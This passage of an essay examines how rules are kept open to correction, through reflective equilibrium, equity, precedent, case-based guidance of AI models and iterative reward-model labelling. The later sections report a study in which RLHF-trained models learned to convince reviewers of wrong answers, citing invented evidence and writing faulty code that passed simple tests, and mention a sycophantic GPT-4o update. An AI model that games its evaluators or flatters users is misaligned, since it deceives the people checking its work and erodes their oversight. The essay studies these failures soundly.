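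PhilArchive listed no works citing Zhao's article in late 2025, but a paper on a different question bears on it. In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) argues that reductive realists can avoid the charge of relativism by copying many quasi-realist moves, and that the remaining difference between their view and expressivism is unimportant. If he is right, it would be surprising if simplicity were a guide to moral truth for one group and only a matter of taste for the other.

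### Reasons other than truth

An anti-realist might still prefer simple principles for reasons of fairness. Shelly Kagan objects to *dangling distinctions*, his term for distinctions that people treat as morally important although no more general distinction explains why. He imagines a slaveholder who finds that a principle based on skin colour matches his intuitions about when a gentleman must help someone being whipped, but the match does nothing to justify the principle. Kagan thinks that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is also dangling, and that we should abandon it.

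Zhao answers that people don't find all such distinctions arbitrary. Most of us think it matters whether someone is a friend or a stranger, and don't feel this needs a deeper explanation. We also think deliberately drowning a person is worse than letting him drown, and we are surer of this than we are that every moral distinction must have a deeper explanation. Explanations have to stop somewhere, so Kagan's own theory contains a dangling distinction, between bringing about the most good and bringing about less. The objection to moral distinctions based on skin colour is convincing, but it doesn't justify overruling judgments in general for the sake of simplicity.

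Other anti-realists may just like simple principles. Jonathan Bennett said he liked general principles because he wanted to be "whole and interconnected" as a person. Zhao compares acting on this preference to insisting on a film when everyone else in the group wants to go to the park. We use moral rules to tell other people what to do and to judge when they deserve blame, so condemning them by a rule that rests on our own taste would be self-assertive.

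The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks the same question as Zhao, and he too finds that a bare preference for order counts for little against suffering or joy. But he defends consistency even for anti-realists. Someone might resolve to blame people who let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, not to blame people who buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and to treat the two groups alike. Nobody can carry out all three resolutions, whatever the truth about metaethics. This is a good reason for the friends to change either their rule or their verdict on the party, but it doesn't favor either change, because adding an exception for welcome surprises would be just as consistent as condemning the host.

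Carlsmith is more doubtful about arguments that appeal to lost money. A person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A might pay for a series of swaps that leaves her with the option she started with and less money. Some people conclude that anyone who wants to avoid such losses should make her preferences coherent. Carlsmith replies that she can make them coherent only by giving up one of them, and that preference may matter more to her than the money.

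Finally, a simple rule might be easier to use. Zhao objects that ease of use is the wrong kind of reason to believe that an act is right, and that it provides no way to decide how much fit to give up for convenience. He adds that people usually judge everyday cases without effort, whereas a utilitarian may have to work out the consequences of many possible acts. But when people apply a rule on its own, they don't make those judgments, so convenience matters more than Zhao allows. A lending club could sensibly choose a short rule that its treasurer can apply reliably over a longer one with an exception for every kind of harmless surprise, but it would still have no reason to think that the host wronged his friend.

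## How rules are kept open to correction by new judgments

The members of the second lending club objected to the treasurer's ruling because they happened to hear about the invented daughter. If he had quietly collected the money, nobody would have judged the case, and the rule would have looked as good as ever. People who want to keep correcting a rule therefore need a way to make sure someone reviews cases. Philosophers, judges and AI developers have devised ways to do this.

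### Adjusting rules and verdicts to each other

Nelson Goodman described one way of keeping rules open to correction in *The New Riddle of Induction* (1954), where he asked what justifies a rule of logic. People defend a particular inference by showing that it follows valid rules, and they defend the rules by showing that they agree with the inferences people accept. They amend a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this looks circular, but thought the circle was virtuous. He compared it to defining a word. A definition of "tree" has to cover the things that people already call trees, and people can then use it to settle doubtful cases. Occasionally they change how they use a word to fit its definition, as they did when they accepted a definition of "fish" that excludes whales.

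John Rawls applied the same idea to ethics, and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he named its goal *reflective equilibrium*. Cath (2016), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, divides the method into three stages:

1. A person collects her initial judgments on a subject.
2. She looks for principles that would have led her to the same judgments if she had simply applied them.
3. Where principles and judgments conflict, she revises either, going back and forth until they agree.

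A conflict between a rule and a judgment triggers a correction. When the friends hear about the invented daughter, their rule and their verdict disagree, so they have to change one of them, but the method does not specify which. Cath notes that its defenders say rather little about how to choose, except that the choice should reflect how firmly a person holds the judgment and how powerful the principle is. McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, concludes that the method does not help with the pressing disputes about how to do ethics, which include how far to trust verdicts on outlandish cases.

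Rawls restricted which judgments count. In 1951 he wanted them to come from competent judges, meaning adults of intellectual integrity with a basic education, who reached their verdicts without consciously applying a principle. The second condition matters for correction because if a treasurer consults the rule and announces that the neighbour must pay, that verdict was bound to agree with the rule and can't count as evidence for it. Moral philosophers may have a similar problem, because they have spent years with their theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a proposal that they should test their principles against the public's verdicts on cases instead of their own.

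By 1971 Rawls was asking for judgments that people make calmly, with confidence, and with nothing to gain or lose. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, object that these conditions may exclude useful evidence. Someone who thinks "I am being treated unfairly here" has a stake and may be upset. Rawls could reply that her judgment still counts if she would make it about a stranger. Rechnitzer and Schmidt answer that she shouldn't have to pass this test before anyone listens to her, since people can revise her judgment later if it turns out to be mistaken. They seem right, at least where the aim is to find a rule's mistakes, because the person whom a rule treats badly is often the first to notice and sometimes the only one.

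### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person fits principles to her initial judgments and smooths out a few irregularities. The friends had roughly reached this point with their four verdicts and one-sentence rule, and nothing in the narrow method would have led them to think about a deathbed promise.

In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from other fields, such as psychology. The friends would then have to consider the balancing rule, and anyone comparing the two rules carefully would look for a case where they disagree. The wide method can therefore uncover a mistake before a case comes up that would reveal it. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every relevant principle and argument, so in practice the search stops early.

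Norman Daniels added that the outside theories need support of their own. Suppose the treasurer defends his rule with a theory that trust collapses whenever people break uncoerced promises, and his only evidence for the theory is that the friends condemned some broken promises. The theory then adds nothing to the verdicts he started with. It would add something if he had also seen what happened to other clubs.

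### Whether reflection removes bad judgments

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that someone could follow the method perfectly and still end up with unreasonable views. They imagine a man who calmly and confidently judges that people are morally required to kill at random occasionally. He gains nothing from this belief, and he could adjust his other beliefs until they agreed with it. They contrast him with someone who starts with baseless assumptions about fruit flies but will have to abandon them if he uses the best scientific methods correctly.

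Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that wide equilibrium requires much more than consistency. The man has to answer the arguments against random killing, including those based on human rights or the Golden Rule, and he can't disregard them just because they are inconvenient. Rechnitzer and Schmidt admit that his belief might survive this, but think it extremely unlikely. Cath says the man will soon drop the belief if his other beliefs are like ours, because it will conflict with nearly all of them. He may keep it if he has many other perverse beliefs, or holds this one far more firmly than anything else, but he is then so unlike us that Cath finds it less obvious that he is being unreasonable.

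These replies deal well with a lone eccentric, but less well with a prejudice that a whole society shares, because people build other beliefs around it. Kant's neighbours could have supported their belief in the superiority of husbands with what they had learned about women's nature, scripture and the law. Bringing all these beliefs into agreement would have made the prejudice harder to remove.

Peter Singer has pressed this worry since 1974, when he suggested that our moral intuitions probably come from sources such as "discarded religious systems" and "warped views of sex and bodily functions". In 2005 he applied it to the trolley cases. People have always been able to kill someone by pushing them, but have been able to do it by diverting a trolley only for the last century or two. Singer thinks this explains why people object much more strongly to pushing someone than to diverting the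 trolley, but he sees no moral importance in how long a way of killing has been available.

Defenders answer that people seeking wide equilibrium can take Singer's explanation into account and discount the judgments it discredits. Singer thinks a method that can accommodate any criticism this way has almost no content. T. M. Scanlon, a leading defender, accepts most of this objection but says the method does rule out privileging or dismissing a whole class of judgments in advance.

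The defenders are right that reflection can remove a shared prejudice, but in Singer's example the correction starts with a theory about evolution and emotion. Someone had to supply that theory, because more reflection on the trolley cases would not have produced it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that even professional philosophers' verdicts depended on the order in which they read the cases, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. A philosopher working alone would have trouble noticing this effect in her own verdicts.

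Some philosophers would also let a rule survive a conflict with judgment. In *Practical Equilibrium*, Eggleston (2010) proposes that a theory can be in harmony with an intuition either by implying it or by implying that it is good for people to have it. Utilitarianism implies that officials may sometimes punish an innocent man. A utilitarian could add that people behave better if they are convinced this is always wrong, so it is good for them to have that conviction. On Eggleston's proposal, the conviction then no longer counts against the theory. This may be a sensible way to choose a moral theory, but it would be a poor way to run a lending club, because the treasurer could tell the members he approves of their strong feelings about liars and still collect the money.

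### Equity and the discretion of judges

Aristotle described a way to correct a rule's result in one case without changing the rule's wording. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book V, chapter 10), he says that laws have to speak generally, although on some subjects no general statement is always correct. Legislators therefore provide for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes go wrong. When it does, the judge should decide as the legislator would have if present, and as he would have written the law had he known of the case. Aristotle calls this *equity*. He attributes the error to the variety of human affairs, not to the law or the legislator. He compares equity to the lead rulers that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to follow the shape of the stone.

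Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives the example of a law against wounding people with an iron instrument. A man who hits somebody while wearing an iron ring is guilty under the wording of the law, but equity acquits him because the lawmaker was presumably thinking of weapons.

A judge who asks what the legislator would have said is making a prediction. The treasurer could check his prediction by asking the friends, but a judge usually can't ask the legislator, who may be long dead. She may then mistake her own opinion for his. People made this complaint about the English Court of Chancery, which for centuries gave relief from the strict common law. The seventeenth-century scholar John Selden joked that its justice was as uncertain as a measure based on the length of the Chancellor's foot, which varied from one Chancellor to the next.

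Letting judges depart from a rule can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a rule gives the wrong result in 2 cases out of 100. A judge with the power to depart from it corrects both but also makes exceptions in 5% of the other 98 cases, where the rule was right. She removes two errors and adds about five. To improve on the rule, she would have to make exceptions in fewer than about 2% of those 98 cases. That limit gets stricter as the rule gets more accurate, which supports Frederick Schauer's argument for binding officials who can't reliably tell when a rule has failed. If the rule were wrong in 20 cases out of 100, the same judge would remove 20 errors and add four.

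Equity also depends on somebody bringing the case. The man with the ring has a strong reason to plead that the law was never meant for him. But if the judge acquits him and the law's wording stays the same, the next man with a ring has to make the same plea, unless the court records its reason and treats it as binding in later cases. Chancery increasingly did this. By 1818 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, insisted that the court's doctrines should be almost as settled as those of the common law, and said that nothing would pain him more than to have justified the joke about the Chancellor's foot.

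### Precedent

In a system of precedent, judges correct rules by deciding cases, and later judges have to respect what they decided. A court can *distinguish* an earlier case by pointing to a relevant difference in the new one. The philosopher John Horty has worked out a precise account of how far this freedom goes, which he calls the *reason model*. A court has before it some reasons for each side. It decides for one side and gives a rule that states which reasons led it to do so. Two principles then apply:

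The reasons in the court's rule outweigh all the opposing reasons in that case, separately or together. A later court may reach any decision that ranks reasons consistently with earlier decisions.

Suppose the first lending club becomes a small court and hears the neighbour's case first. The man lied to get the neighbour's promise, which favours releasing the neighbour. But the neighbour made the promise in writing, and the man has already spent money because of it. The club releases the neighbour and gives the rule "a promise obtained by lying need not be kept". It has now ranked the lie above the writing and the spending together.

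In a second case, another liar has spent money because of a promise, but nothing is in writing. The club has to release the person who made the promise, because holding her to it on account of the spending would rank spending above a lie and contradict the first decision. If keeping the promise would also cost her a month's wages, that would only be a further reason to release her.

In a third case, the liar has a written promise, and his elderly mother, who knew nothing of the lie, will lose her home unless the money arrives. The club has never weighed a lie against an innocent person's home, so it may decide either way. If it orders payment, it has to give the mother's home as the reason. It can't rely on the written promise alone, because it decided in the first case that a lie outweighs one. The original rule then has an exception, "unless an innocent person would lose her home", and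 still gives the right result for the neighbour. Horty has proved that his requirement is equivalent to a more traditional account, in which a later court may narrow an earlier rule only if the narrower rule still fits all the earlier decisions.

A court working this way does not have to foresee the mother's case when it writes its first rule, and it keeps the correction for later cases. It has more freedom than the treasurer but less than Aristotle's judge, and how much less depends on the rule each court chooses. If the neighbour had also been poor, and the club had released him because of both the lie and his poverty, it would still have been free to decide whether a lie alone justifies release.

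Some critics say that the constraint barely limits courts, since every case contains some new combination of reasons. The new reason does have to favour the side that the court now wants to win, which a liar's red hair would not. But the court decides what counts as a reason, so a determined court has plenty of room to avoid the constraint. The opposite problem is that a bad early decision binds later courts until a court with the power to overrule it does so. If the club had misjudged its first case, it would have had to repeat the mistake in the second.

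In Horty's basic model, each reason also favours the same side in every case. Jonathan Dancy would object that a written promise might sometimes favour release, for example if the liar had insisted on a written promise as part of a planned fraud. The club could list "insisted on a written promise in order to defraud" as a separate reason, but only after somebody had noticed the difference.

### Guiding AI models by stored cases

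AI researchers have proposed giving models a collection of decided cases as well as a constitution. In 2023 Kevin Feng and colleagues described how developers could build such a collection. The developers would start with real questions that people might ask an AI system in a field such as law or medicine, and ask experts which features of a question matter. A language model would vary these features to produce new cases, and members of the public would judge the cases. Developers could then use the verdicts as precedents.

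Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang tested a related method with five groups and two kinds of decision. They compared how well decisions guided by a group's past cases and decisions guided by a written constitution matched the group's own verdicts. In four of the five groups, the decisions guided by cases matched significantly better, by 16 to 23 percentage points when people made the decisions and 21 to 33 points when language models did.

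These large differences make sense given how differently models interpret the same principle. "Excessive detail" is vague, but a few answers that people have judged too detailed show what they mean by it. The result concerns prediction, however, and a model that decides by looking up similar cases still decides alone. In the case of the invented daughter, it might pick either the unpaid debt or the promise made under threat as the closest of the friends' four cases, and those two have opposite verdicts. In court, the losing side's lawyer would argue about which case is closer. A stored collection can correct a model's rule only if people keep adding verdicts on cases that the model has handled badly.

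### Fresh labels on new answers

Developers who train a language model against a reward model can also ask people to judge what the training has produced. They repeat a loop:

1. They train the language model, or policy, to score highly on the current reward model.
2. They collect new answers from the trained policy.
3. People compare these answers without seeing their scores.
4. The developers add the comparisons to the old ones, retrain the reward model, and start again.

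Anthropic reported in 2022 that it had updated its reward models and policies in this way roughly once a week.

The loop works because overoptimisation makes a reward model's mistakes common. In the earlier example, a bad answer made up one in 1,000 answers at first, but 63% of the answers selected for their high scores. Someone who reads 100 answers from the starting model has about a 10% chance of seeing the problem, compared with 95% for someone who reads three of the selected answers. A few judgments of the new answers can therefore be more useful than many judgments of the old ones.

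Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi studied repeated rounds of this kind in 2025. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from one round to the next, as the reward models came closer to the preferences they were meant to capture, but each round helped less than the one before. Starting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover if they had overoptimised early. The researchers used simulated preferences, so their results are better evidence for the logic of the loop than for how much fresh human labels would help.

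People can correct a reward model only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's computer programs or its answers to questions about long passages. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. After this training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Some answers cited invented evidence, and some faulty programs passed the simple tests that people tried. If developers had used these verdicts for further training, they would have rewarded the model for being persuasive.

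The experiment deliberately limited the time for each check, and longer checks would have caught some of these errors. But developers who label thousands of answers also have to limit the time spent on each, and as models take on harder work, fewer people can check it at all.

Another problem arises when people judge by the rule they are supposed to be checking. In 2025 Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara had about 400 people label texts on subjective questions, and showed some of them labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions did not make people faster, but people felt more confident and followed the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed. A developer who compared these labels with the model's would find reassuring agreement, but the model's suggestions would have caused much of it. Hiding the model's output, as in the third step of the loop,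 removes this direct influence. It won't help with people who have read so many chatbot answers that they now think good answers resemble them. In 1951 Rawls proposed that judges should not consciously apply the principles they are testing, but this condition would not exclude these people, because they would not know they were doing it.

### Who notices that a rule has gone wrong

The arrangements all depend on a person who disagrees with the rule, but they find that person in different ways.

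| Arrangement | Who notices a mistake | Mistakes they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective equilibrium | Someone who thinks of a difficult case or meets a good argument | Cases nobody imagines, and prejudices that everybody shares |
| Equity | A person the rule would harm, and the judge who hears her | Harm to people who can't bring a case |
| Precedent | The losing side, which looks for a difference from earlier cases | Mistakes that neither side wants to mention |
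| Fresh labels | A reviewer who reads some of the new answers | Rare mistakes, and those she can't recognise |

Courts can rely on complaints because a bad ruling usually hurts somebody who knows about it. The neighbour will protest if the treasurer makes him pay a liar. But if the treasurer wrongly excuses someone from a promise to a dead friend, the friend can't complain. People also can't complain about a rule they don't know about. The applicants whom St George's Hospital Medical School turned down because of their names received ordinary rejections, which didn't show that a program had marked them down. Two senior lecturers at the school, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality.

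A user who gets a flattering answer from a chatbot is even less likely to complain, because she likes the answer. Expert testers, rather than users, raised the early doubts about OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

Reviewers who pick cases at random don't need anyone to complain, but they need to look at many cases. If one in 200 of the treasurer's rulings is wrong, a member who reviews 20 of them has only about a 10% chance of seeing a wrong one. She would have to review about 600 to have a 95% chance. She can save effort by focusing on rulings where two reasonable rules disagree, as the friends' sentence and the balancing rule do about the deathbed promise. But she will then miss any mistake the two rules share.

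However she picks the cases, she should reach her own verdict from the facts before she learns what the treasurer decided. She also needs more facts than the rule uses. If the treasurer's form has boxes only for harm and coercion, the file will not show that there was no daughter, and she will probably agree with him that the neighbour should pay.
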